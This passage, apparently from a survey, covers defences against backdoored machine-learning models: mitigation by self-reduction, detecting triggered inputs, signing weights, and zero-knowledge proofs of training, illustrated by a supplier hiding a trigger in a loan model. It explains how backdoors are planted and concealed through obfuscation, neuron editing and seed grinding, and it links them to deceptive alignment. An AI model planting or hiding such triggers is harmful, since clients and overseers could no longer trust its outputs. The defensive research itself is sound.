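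The density of x′ at distance r from x* should be proportional to r^(n−1), where n is the number of dimensions. If the line has length t, the client can achieve this by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and placing x′ at distance t·u^(1/n) from x*. The paper's correlated sampling lemma shows that x and x′ then have the same uniform distribution over any bounded convex region. If the true function is linear, the client can draw a straight line through the two answers and extend it back to x*. The client repeats this many times and takes the median of the values at x*.

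Extending the line magnifies errors. In 100 dimensions, both points usually lie in the last few per cent of the line, close together and far from x*, so a small error in either answer tilts the line a lot. The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the truth only if the model is within δ/(20n) of the correct label on at least 99 per cent of inputs. A bank that wanted scores accurate to 0.1 for applications with 100 numbers would need a model accurate to 0.00005. The attacker can still choose any answer within δ of the truth.

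A refined version limits this if the noise in the true labels is symmetric and independent of the input. The attacker can then introduce systematic bias only through errors that grow or shrink steadily with distance from x*. The client estimates this bias from fresh labelled examples and subtracts it. This makes the answers right on average for every input, and errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n.

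For polynomials of degree d, the client uses d + 1 points on the line, and errors are magnified much more. With the constants in the proof, a quadratic in 100 variables requires a model about four billion times as accurate as the answer the client wants. A network that computes with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits, could hardly be that accurate.

Better analysis might reduce the constant, but some magnification seems unavoidable. On the unit ball in 100 dimensions, the zero function and 1 − ‖x‖² differ by 1 at the centre but by only 0.02 on average, because nearly all the volume lies near the surface. A model that always outputs 0 fits both well, so the client can't determine which value is right at the centre by querying it.

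### Rebuilding the whole model

For some functions of ±1 bits, the client can produce a complete clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. Any function of ±1 bits is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. The function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in absolute value.

The client first runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the suspect model and lists all the parities with large weights. If the model is close enough to a τ-heavy true function, each of its weights must be close to the true one, so the list contains exactly the parities that occur in the true function. The attacker cannot add or remove any without making the model noticeably less accurate. The client then discards the model and estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples. The result depends on the supplier's model only through the list, which would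 have been the same for an honest model.

The class includes shallow decision trees, which classify an input by checking one bit at a time. For a tree that checks at most log₂ n of n bits, τ is 2/n. With n = 1,024, the tree checks up to ten bits. A client who had only random examples would have to consider more than 10^23 parities of up to ten bits, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn even simpler functions of this kind. A client who can query the suspect model can solve the problem in polynomial time. However, the theorem permits an error rate of at most 1/(36n²), or about one mistake in 38 million inputs.

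### What the client saves

| True function | Learning afresh | Mitigation | Accuracy the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in n real variables | At least on the order of n labelled examples | No labelled examples; the number of queries doesn't depend on n | Within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs |
| Polynomial of degree d in n real variables | At least n to a power proportional to d | No labelled examples; the number of queries grows in proportion to d | Within δ/O(nd²)^d on all but a share 1/(20d) |
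| Decision tree with log₂ n questions on n bits | Best known method takes about n^(log n) steps | Polynomial time, with some labelled examples | Error rate at most 1/(36n²) |

In the linear case, the correction saves labels more than computation. With the paper's constants, getting the chance of a bad answer below 1 in 5,000 takes up to 6,400 queries for each input. If the labels contain no noise, 101 examples are enough to determine a linear function of 100 variables exactly, so a bank with those examples would do better to fit the function itself. The correction would be preferable only with many more variables or very expensive labels.

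The case is stronger for the decision trees, because large ones appear to be infeasible to relearn. But a client who cannot feasibly learn a model also has to find a supplier who can deliver an almost perfect one.

### Functions without structure

All these methods rely on a known relation between the true answer at one input and the true answers at others. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse the case where no such relation exists. Suppose a separate coin toss decided the correct answer to every application. The bank could then know a million answers and still be unable to predict the next one better than chance. A mitigator that used k labelled examples and q queries could do no better than a table of the answers it had seen, and a client could build an equally good table from about 2(k + q) examples without the supplier's model. They also cite a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies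 that queries don't substantially reduce the number of examples needed by methods that must work for every distribution of inputs.

Smoothing also needs structure, but only the weaker kind in which similar inputs have similar answers. This is plausible for photographs and at least partly true of loan applications. Oblivious defence needs a relation that connects distant inputs, such as the equation for a line. Its theorems also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region or over all strings of bits. Real loan applications are not distributed this way, because income, age and the amount requested depend on one another.

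Nobody has shown that natural language has the structure that a self-reduction needs. A self-reduction for a language model would have to turn a prompt into several others, each resembling a random prompt from an ordinary user, and then combine the replies into an answer to the original. Paraphrasing doesn't achieve this because a paraphrase has the same subject as the original, so a trainer could corrupt the replies to all paraphrases, just as she can corrupt a neighbourhood in smoothing. Replies to unrelated prompts would be safer, but there is no known rule for combining them.

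The 2024 paper proves theorems but reports no experiments. It suggests looking for wider families of functions with this property that occur in real data, and using the model's weights as well as its answers. In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann still listed as open questions whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful way", how well such methods work in practice, and whether smoothing and oblivious defence can be combined.

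## Recognising a triggered input as it arrives

Smoothing and oblivious defence change how the client computes every answer, whether or not the input is an attack. The client could instead examine each input as it arrives and refuse the suspicious ones. A triggered input contains whatever activates the backdoor, so the client has evidence that someone inspecting only the model lacks. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this evidence is enough to recognise a triggered input.

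### A game with a random trigger

An attacker and a defender play a game defined for a fixed class F of functions that output yes or no, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance draws an input x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
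4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with x*. He has to say which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function he receives and can draw random inputs from D, labelled with that function's outputs. If the attacker cannot find a suitable f*, the defender wins automatically. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

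In the 2022 constructions, the key holder can alter any input to activate the backdoor. Here the backdoor only has to work on one input, which comes from the same distribution as all the others, so the defender can't detect it by checking whether it looks unusual.

Hiding the backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose x* herself, or even see x* before choosing f. Suppose F consists of the functions that accept exactly one n-bit string. Once she has seen x*, she can pick an f that accepts only x* and an f* that accepts only some other random string. Whether he receives f or f*, the defender sees a function that accepts one random string, together with an unrelated random string, so he can only guess. If she has to choose f first, it will almost never accept x*. She then has to pick an f* that does, and the defender can check for that.

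### Learning the model again

The defender's basic strategy is to predict the honest function's output on the incoming input and compare it with the suspect function's output. He learns to predict it from the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, since nearly all of those outputs match the honest function's.

Suppose an application consists of a single credit score between 1 and 1,000,000, with every score equally likely. The class contains every rule that approves all scores at or above some cut-off, with at most one exception. The honest model approves scores of 600,000 and above. A random draw gives the score 412,345, which this model rejects. The attacker adds an exception that approves it, so the two models differ on one score in a million.

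The defender receives the altered model and the score 412,345. He runs the model on 999 random scores and finds the simplest rule that fits the answers. There is about a 0.1 per cent chance that his sample includes 412,345. Otherwise, he sees only refusals below 600,000 and predicts a refusal. The model approves, so he rejects the input. With the honest model and an ordinary score, he could predict the answer wrongly only if the score fell between the highest refused score and the lowest approved score in his sample, a gap that contains about 0.2 per cent of all scores.

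A larger sample gives better predictions but is more likely to include an input that the attacker has changed. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) examples, or 200,000 in this case, which limits the chance of including a changed input to 20 per cent. The defender repeats the procedure with new samples and takes a majority vote, so an occasional contaminated sample does no harm.

### VC dimension

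The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class almost entirely determines how well a defender with unlimited computing time can do. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for the credit-score rules, because the class contains a rule for each of the eight patterns of approvals and refusals on any three scores, but no rule that approves the first and third of four increasing scores while refusing the second and fourth.

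If the VC dimension is d, the defender can keep his chance of losing below 15dε. The attacker can force it to at least (d − 1)ε/2, capped at the 50 per cent that guessing would give. For the credit scores, these bounds are 45 in a million and 1 in a million.

The attacker's side of the proof uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker puts probability ε on each of d − 1 of them and the rest on the last one. She then picks the honest labels at random and flips the label of x*. The result is another random labelling, as plausible as the original, so the defender learns nothing about the right answer for x* from the other answers.

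The VC dimension d of a neural network is usually at least on the order of its number of weights. For d = 10 million, the upper bound is better than guessing only if ε, the fraction of inputs the trigger affects, is below about 3 in a billion. A 128-bit trigger affects about 3 in 10^39 inputs, so the network's size alone would not stop a defender with unlimited computing power. However, the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time.

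### Defenders with limited time

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method achieves any desired confidence once ε is below some inverse polynomial. They compare this with efficient learnability in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model. A class is efficiently learnable in that model if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random labelled examples, whatever their distribution.

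Efficient PAC learning implies efficient defence, because the defender can replace the exponential-time predictor with the learning algorithm. However, this defence still takes a lot of computation. The proof uses slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes, so 99 per cent confidence requires learning 922 new functions. A client who can do this has in effect distilled the supplier's model many times, and could simply use the new models' answers instead.

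In a second strategy, which avoids learning from scratch, the defender draws a random function near the suspect one and compares their answers on the input. The draw gives exponentially less weight to functions that disagree with the suspect one more often. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating this for neural networks by drawing random weights close to the suspect model's, but they report no experiments.

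The converse fails because some classes are easy to defend but infeasible to learn. One example is a class of 2^n functions in which each function's output on each n-bit input is an independent coin toss. For n = 20, there are about a million such functions, and even the two most similar should disagree on more than 49 per cent of inputs. The attacker therefore cannot find an f* close to f, and the defender wins by accepting every input. The class is infeasible to learn because no polynomial-time learner can predict coin tosses it hasn't seen.

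This is a rather trivial win for the defender, so the construction also allows each function one listed exception. The attacker can then always plant a backdoor, and the defender detects it by checking whether the input is the listed exception. The proof assumes a random oracle, an idealised source of random bits that every program can query. Without one, the functions would need tables of exponential size. Ordinary pseudorandom functions are conjectured to work instead.

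### Obfuscation defeats the defender

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing whether an input is triggered when the function may be any polynomial-size circuit. The attacker's honest function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key K. She chooses one whose key she can "puncture" at x*. The punctured key gives the right answer on every other input, but the answer at x* still looks like a coin toss to someone who has only the punctured key.

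Her backdoored function f* contains the punctured key and, stored separately, the wrong answer for x*. The proof uses a third function that contains the same punctured key but the right answer for x*. This third function behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes it indistinguishable from f. It differs from f* only in one stored bit, and nobody with only the punctured key can tell whether that bit is right. So the defender can't distinguish f with a random input from f* with x*.

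This attack works only because the defender's computing time is limited. If each circuit can be described in a billion bits, the class of circuits has a VC dimension of at most a billion. If inputs are also 128 bits long and the attacker changes the answer on only one of them, a defender with unlimited computing time would lose less than once in 10^28 games.

The defender would also win easily if he had the original key, because he could compute the right answer for x* and compare. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying games in which the defender knows more about how the function was made.

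### How deep a decision tree goes

Decision trees allow a much faster defence than learning, at least when all n-bit inputs are equally likely. The defender follows the given input through the tree to the leaf that holds its answer, counts the different bits checked along the way, and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99 per cent confidence. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k). At depth 17 this probability is less than 1 in 100,000, so the leaves at depth 17 or more together receive less than 1 per cent of random inputs. The defender rejects any input that reaches one of these leaves.

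Suppose f* differs from f on less than one input in 10^10. The input x* almost certainly reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less in the honest tree f, and it reaches a leaf at some depth k in f*. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Such inputs have to match x* on at most 16 + k bits, so they make up at least 2^(−16−k) of all inputs. This fraction must be below 10^(−10), so k is at least 18 and the defender rejects x*.

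The method needs no labelled examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. However, it relies on the bits being independent, which they aren't in real loan applications.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function computed its answer. They are particularly interested in mechanistic defences because of the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model, training a replacement on its answers might produce another deceptive one.

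Mechanistic defences can fail on slightly richer functions. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula where checking each gate for an unusual combination of values does not reveal the triggered input. The honest formula is true when the last two of its n bits are both 1. The backdoored one is also true when every bit except the last is 1, which adds only one input. It can be written so that every gate receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no gate receives an unusual combination on the triggered input.

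### Refusing an input or answering it correctly

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask whether recognising a bad input is harder than answering it correctly. They assume that the trainer is honest and works with the defender, so the attacker can only send inputs.

The trainer sends the attacker a model f and may keep some private data for the defender. The attacker replies with a batch x of inputs. In defence by detection, the defender returns a flag b, which is 1 if he considers the batch suspicious. In defence by mitigation, he returns a list y of answers along with the flag. Both kinds require f to be accurate on ordinary inputs and the defender to flag ordinary batches only rarely. They differ in the third condition, soundness, where err is the share of wrong answers in the batch:

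detection: Pr[err(x, f(x)) > ε and b = 0] ≤ δ + negl(n)

mitigation: Pr[err(x, y) > ε and b = 0] ≤ δ + negl(n)

For classification, where each input has one right answer, a task has a defence by detection exactly when it has a defence by mitigation. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns the model f's answers along with its flag. To build a detector from a mitigator, the defender runs the mitigator on the batch and flags the batch if the mitigator's answers differ from f's on more than a fraction 4ε of the inputs.

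With ε = 1 per cent and a batch of 1,000 ordinary applications, f and the mitigator each make at most about 20 mistakes, so they disagree on at most 40 and the defender raises no flag. If the attacker finds a batch on which f makes more than 70 mistakes and the two still disagree on at most 40, the mitigator must have made more than 30 mistakes, which its guarantee makes unlikely. The conversion loses small constant factors but takes little extra time. Gluch and Goldwasser contrast it with Tramèr's earlier conversion for small perturbations, which isn't computationally efficient.

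They do not claim the equivalence for backdoored models. Still, detecting a trigger by comparing answers requires only an accurate model and a mitigator that stays correct under attack. If smoothing protects a bank against a certain backdoor, the bank could presumably also flag any application on which the smoothed and original answers differ.

### A task where only mitigation works

The comparison fails for generative tasks, where an input has many acceptable outputs. Two good language models will rarely give the same reply, so a difference between their replies is not evidence of a trigger. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for some generative tasks, mitigation is possible but detection is not. They construct such a task from three cryptographic tools.

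Digital signatures make training data scarce. Every example contains a fresh, unforgeable signature on the same message, so counting the different signatures someone holds measures how many examples they have seen.

Succinct zero-knowledge proofs (zk-SNARKs) let someone prove that they know k different signatures without revealing them. A question at level k contains such a proof for k signatures. A correct answer must contain a proof for at least k + √k signatures, rounded down, so it can serve as a harder question. Ordinary questions are at level k with probability 2^(−k), so they are almost always easy.

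Suppose a trainer has collected 10,000 signatures and stores proofs for 100 of them, 200 of them and so on up to 10,000. An attacker with only a handful of examples of her own starts with a question at level 1, gets an answer at level 100, and sends it back as the next question. After 100 rounds she has a question at level 10,000. The right answer would need a proof for 10,100 signatures, which the model doesn't have.

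The mitigator collects 200 fresh signatures and adds them to the 10,000 that the trainer kept private. It can prove knowledge of up to 10,200 signatures and answers the question correctly. The attacker could not have asked a much harder question, because the proofs she extracted from the model do not reveal the signatures behind them.

A detector could still recognise such a question by reading its difficulty level. Fully homomorphic encryption prevents this by hiding the level while letting the model compute an answer without decrypting the question. Half of all ordinary questions arrive encrypted, so when the attacker encrypts her hard question, the detector can't distinguish it from an encrypted easy one.

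She also has to be sure that the model fails on encrypted questions, since a trainer might have hidden a stronger method for those. The task therefore uses an identity-based version of the encryption, in which each identity has its own decryption key, and the examples include a few of these keys. She can encrypt a question under an identity whose key she holds, then decrypt the model's answer and check it.

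In the theorem, a model trained on K examples has a mitigator that needs only on the order of √K additional examples. No detector works against an attacker who uses a constant number of examples, even if the detector can use any polynomial number.

The rule for scoring answers, as printed, has two mistakes. It counts a malformed answer as correct, so a model that returned only gibberish would never be marked wrong. It also counts every answer to a question with an invalid proof as wrong, so an attacker could defeat the mitigator with one such question. The argument works if answers to questions with invalid proofs never count as wrong and malformed answers to valid questions always do.

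The game also ends after one batch. In a service where the attacker could read each answer before sending her next question, the mitigator's answer to her level-10,000 question would give her a question at level 10,100. The answer to that would give her one at level 10,200, which the mitigator couldn't answer without more signatures. The theorem concerns a specially designed task, so it doesn't show that detection is impossible for ordinary chatbots. Cryptographers have proved related hardness results for filters on language models.

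### Clean-looking models with recognisable triggers

In the game of Christiano and colleagues, an attacker who defeats every efficient defender has also made her model undetectable, because a defender who could distinguish f* from f by inspection would win without looking at the input. The converse doesn't hold, since an undetectable model can have triggered inputs that are easy to recognise.

In the obfuscated loan model of Kalavasis and colleagues, the trigger sits in the last binary digits of the application. The bank can replace those digits with random ones and run the model again. If the honest model hardly depends on those digits, a changed decision is strong evidence of a trigger. With the cosine-feature backdoor, the key moves the input so far that checking the input's length might be enough to detect the trigger.

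These checks do not contradict the theorem about obfuscated circuits. The honest function in the theorem is pseudorandom, so its answers to other inputs don't help predict its answer to x*. The checks rely on the bank's model giving similar answers to similar applications. A trainer who expected these checks could spread the trigger over features that the bank can't change without affecting the decision.

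The learning strategy is less reliable against such backdoors than in the game, because its guarantee covers an x* drawn at random from D, whereas Snoogle's customer alters an application on purpose. A newly learned model could be accurate on average and still be wrong about the altered application.

A client can also know that a model has a backdoor and be unable to recognise the inputs that activate it. Suppose the attacker delivers the obfuscated pseudorandom function f* and tells the client about the backdoor. By the theorem, f* with x* looks the same as f with a random input. Since f* on its own also looks like f, f* with a fresh random input looks the same as well. The client therefore can't distinguish x* from a random input.

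## Signing inputs and weights, and proving how a model was trained

A client who cannot recognise a triggered input may still be able to check where it came from. If a trusted source signs each input, nobody can alter it without invalidating the signature. Publishers can also sign a model's weights, and a trainer can prove which computation produced them.

### Signed inputs

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) start with any classifier h, even one that is easy to fool. In the simplest version of their construction, the source signs each input x and attaches the signature σ. A new classifier outputs h(x) if σ is valid and otherwise outputs ⋆, which means "tampered".

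An attacker who changes x to a nearby x′ that h gets wrong now also needs a valid signature on x′. Signatures are short, so x′ with its signature would still be close to the original input, and adversarial examples therefore still exist wherever h had them. Someone with unlimited time could find one by trying every possible signature, but an efficient attacker would have to forge a signature.

This version does not fit the usual model of learning, where the learner sees only examples and has no other way to receive the verification key. The full construction therefore draws a fresh key pair for every example and includes the verification key vk in the input. An attacker could then swap in a key of her own, so the source stores vk in an error-correcting code c, which still decodes to the original key after a limited number of changes. The classifier becomes

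h′(x, σ, c) = h(x) if Verify(Decode(c), x, σ) accepts,

h′(x, σ, c) = ⋆ otherwise.

Suppose signatures have 512 bits, the code tolerates 1,000 wrong bits, and an attacker can fool h by changing 10 bits. Given unlimited time, she can fool h′ by changing at most 522 bits. An efficient attacker who may change up to 1,000 bits succeeds no more often than h errs on unaltered inputs, apart from a negligible chance of forging a signature.

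The construction mirrors the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

| | Signature backdoor | Signed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the signing key | The trainer | The source of the data |
| Input with a valid signature | Gets the answer the signer chose | Gets the classifier's ordinary answer |
| Input without one | Gets the classifier's ordinary answer | Is refused |
| What an efficient outsider can't do | Find or copy a triggered input | Alter an input without being noticed |

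A classifier can't always refuse a suspicious input. A car, for example, has to react to a traffic sign even if the picture looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues therefore construct a separate task in which the classifier always answers, and they repeat the signature so often that an attacker can't change every copy. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against this classifier, but attackers with unlimited computing power reduce it to guessing. Garg and colleagues also prove that this kind of robustness requires computational hardness. If unlimited attackers do noticeably better than efficient ones against a classifier whose inputs are easy to sample, then one can generate logical puzzles that almost certainly have solutions but that no efficient algorithm can solve.

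The paper claims only that such tasks exist. A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. A camera that signed its pictures would also sign a picture of a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. The bank's customer writes the application and can include Snoogle's trigger before anyone signs it. An employer could sign the stated income, but the customer would still choose the last digits of the requested amount.

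### Signed weights

Signing the model itself is easier, and companies already do it. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, released a tool for this because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described a standard format for the signatures. The procedure has five steps:

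1. The publisher computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units).
2. The publisher lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files do not change.
4. The client hashes the files he received and compares the results with the manifest.
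5. The client checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that it comes from the publisher he expects.

If someone changes a single weight, the hash of the file containing it changes and step 4 fails. If they also update the manifest to match, step 5 fails. One signature covers the whole manifest, so they also can't combine the weights from one signed release with the tokenizer from another.

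The client has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign an altered model with her own key. The format supports ordinary keys, company certificates and Sigstore, a service that lets publishers sign without guarding a long-term key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore certifies a temporary key for that account and records the signature in a public log. IBM signs its Granite models this way and tells users to check for the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, since an attacker can also get a valid Sigstore signature with her own account.

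Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, developed with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer says that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard, but signing helps only clients who verify the signatures.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes a recent attack in which the researchers planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining the model. An attacker could do this through a compromised account, storage system or development pipeline. Verification fails if she edits the weights in storage after the publisher has signed them, but if she edits them in the pipeline beforehand, the publisher signs the backdoored model. That is roughly what happened at Juniper, which shipped the altered software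 itself.

The same limit applies to a dishonest publisher. Snoogle can sign its backdoored loan model, and the bank will find the signature valid. The signature does give the bank evidence that Snoogle supplied exactly these weights, which could matter if applications containing the trigger are later discovered. The bank can also compare any later copy with the signed original. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let publishers add details such as the training data and hardware used, but a signature on those details would show only who made the claim.

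### Proving a computation

To verify a claim about training, the client needs evidence about the computation. Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, write training as

model = C(data, rand),

where C is a public learning algorithm and rand contains all its random choices. The trainer first publishes a commitment to data and rand. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, which hides its contents but prevents the sender from changing them later. After training, she publishes a commitment to the model and a proof that C turns the committed data and random numbers into that model.

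The proof can be a zk-SNARK, the kind of succinct zero-knowledge proof that appeared in Gluch and Goldwasser's task. An efficient trainer has only a negligible chance of producing an acceptable proof of a false statement. The proof reveals nothing about the data or the weights beyond the truth of the statement. It is also short, and the client can check it much faster than it could repeat the computation.

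Random checks make this speed possible. Suppose the trainer claims that multiplying the matrices A = (1, 2; 3, 4) and B = (5, 6; 7, 8), written row by row, gives C = (19, 22; 43, 50). The client picks a random vector, say (1, 2). Multiplying it by B gives (17, 23), and multiplying that by A gives (63, 143). Multiplying (1, 2) directly by C also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the last entry of C were 51, the client would get (63, 145) and notice the error. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, a wrong product passes for at most 1/p of the possible vectors. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. Proof systems for neural networks apply a related check, called sumcheck, to matrices that the client never sees.

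The trainer has to do much more computation to provide this convenience. She must translate training into exact arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime, commit to intermediate results, and prove that they are consistent with each other. Garg, Goel and colleagues tested their system on logistic regression, a simple model that computes one weighted sum, using 262,144 records of 1,024 features each. Ordinary training took about 1 second. The proof took 3,690 seconds for checks on the data, which the trainer can reuse for other models, and another 518 seconds for the training itself. They did not time a preparatory phase that depends on neither the data nor the model.

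### What training proofs cost

Proving how a deep network was trained means proving every step, including calculating the gradients and updating the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves each step, then combines the proofs recursively into a single short one (*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, 2025). Proving one step takes 882 seconds for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) report less than a second per step for a network of about the same size. But the classifier in Kaizen's test is convolutional, so it uses each weight many times per picture and each step involves much more computation.

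Larger models have so far required shortcuts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that a system called VeriLoRA needs about 250 seconds to prove one LoRA training step for a model with 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also restricts training to a small set of added weights and reports 16.8 seconds per step in its smaller setting. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take almost two days to prove, but a laptop can check the final proof in 0.18 seconds.

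The most recent figures look much better, partly because they are for a different kind of proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight language model, with verification in under half a second. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on them. The proof does not cover the training run, despite "Proof of Training" in the paper's full title. The times are sums of separate benchmarks, mostly on synthetic numbers, and some are interpolated.

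| System | What it proves | Model | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg, Goel and colleagues | A whole training run | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 4,208 s, without the preparatory phase | 27 s |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Training, step by step | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | 882 s per step | 0.13 s |
| Sun and colleagues | Training, step by step | 8-layer network, 10 million weights | Under 1 s per step | Not compared here |
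| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning of added weights | Language model, 13 billion weights | About 250 s per step | Not compared here |
| Liang and colleagues | One test of a finished model | Language model, 13 billion weights | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

The order of events in the test by Liang and colleagues stops a trainer from tuning the model to the test questions or substituting a better model for the test. But the auditor learns no more than she would from an honest query test. A loan model with a signature backdoor would still pass, and the proof of its score would be sound.

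Proving every training step is impractical for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026 they proposed spot checks instead. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training, auditors would record traffic between the machines, and the trainer would later have to prove selected steps. They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. They have not built the system, and they list thirteen open problems.

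Spot checks are better suited to the group's purpose, enforcing limits on the total computing power of a training run, than to finding backdoors. In one check, the auditor verifies 4,605 random entries of a matrix, which almost always exposes a deviation affecting at least 1 per cent of the entries. If Snoogle falsified one entry in 100,000, the same check would catch it less than 5 per cent of the time. If it edited the weights at a single step out of a million, the auditor would notice only by selecting that step.

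### Training between two parties

Secure two-party computation lets a client with private data take part in the training instead of checking a proof afterwards. The two parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. To share the number 7, for example, the bank could keep 52 and send Snoogle 55, which add up to 7 modulo 100. Snoogle can't learn anything about the 7 from the 55 alone. Each party can add shared numbers by itself, but the two have to exchange messages to multiply them.

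Alam and Saalmann explain that a version secure against malicious participants forces the provider to follow the agreed training algorithm and keeps it from learning anything about the client's data. They add that both this method and zk-SNARKs need practical work before they are efficient enough for large models. In the usual protocols, the client must also do part of the work at every step, which defeats the purpose if he hired Snoogle because he lacked computing power.

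### Who chooses the random numbers

A proof of correct execution does not rule out a backdoor if the trainer chooses rand. To plant the cosine-feature backdoor, she runs C as specified and manipulates only rand, filling it with layered vectors. The statement model = C(data, rand) is therefore true, and the proof is valid.

The simplest of the three remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues list is for the client to supply the random numbers. The bank can send a random 256-bit seed, and the specification can name the generator that expands it into as many numbers as training needs. The bank should send the seed only after Snoogle has committed to the data, so that Snoogle can't choose the data to suit the seed. Garg, Goel and colleagues note that their protocol works directly with randomness supplied by the verifier.

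Alternatively, the trainer can prove that she sampled the numbers correctly, for instance by running a named generator on a seed she chooses. This makes the cosine-feature backdoor impractical. Suppose a vector fits a given key if its inner product with the key lies within 0.05 of a half-integer. An honestly sampled vector fits about 10 per cent of the time, so 500 of them all fit with probability 10^(−500), and no feasible search over seeds would find such a set. But Snoogle could still train with a thousand seeds and deliver the model that happens to approve a borderline application from a friend. Cryptographers call this grinding. The generator also has to be sound, unlike Dual_EC_DRBG.

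The remaining remedy is a coin-flipping protocol. The bank picks a random string and sends Snoogle a commitment to it. Snoogle replies with a random string of its own, the bank opens its commitment, and they add the two strings bit by bit to get the seed. If either string is random, so is the seed. Without the commitment, whoever sent their string last could choose the seed. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) cites a theorem that two parties with unlimited computing power can't toss a fair coin, and concludes that commitments are both necessary and sufficient for fair public coins. The paper also points out that fair coins are harder to get when one side must not see them. This would be the case if Snoogle wanted to keep the model secret from an auditor, who could rerun the training if she had the seed and the data.

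Several servers can also toss the coins together, and one honest server is enough to make the result random. However, the last server to open its commitment sees the result before the others do and can refuse to continue. Alam and Saalmann count aborting among the powers that secure protocols always leave to an adversary. If the participants restart after each refusal, a dishonest server can keep refusing until it likes the result.

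A seed from the bank does not reassure outsiders who suspect the bank and Snoogle of working together. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) therefore takes the seed from the latest block of a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers extend together. The trainer can't predict the block, so it can't prepare a model in advance.

Another public source of randomness is a verifiable random function, which lets a key holder compute a random-looking number from an input and prove that the result is correct. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) object in *Verifiable Random Sampling* that publishing the public key fixes the result for every input. A key holder who colludes with the person choosing the input can know the result beforehand, and anyone who influences the input can try many and submit the best. They instead have a quantum computer run random circuits derived from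 the latest block and return the results before a deadline too short for an ordinary computer to fake them. Anyone can check the record, although doing so takes a lot of computation.

| Remedy | What it depends on | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seed from the client | An honest client who sends it after the data are fixed | Outsiders have to trust the client |
| Proof of correct sampling | A sound generator | The trainer can try many seeds |
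| Coin-flipping protocol | At least one honest participant | A participant can refuse to finish |
| Public source of randomness | A source that nobody can predict or steer | Whoever produces a block may be able to bias it slightly |

For a bank that only wants to check its own supplier, sending a seed is enough. The bank can generate the seed by tossing coins, so it doesn't need quantum hardware.

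### Data and instructions that the proof takes for granted

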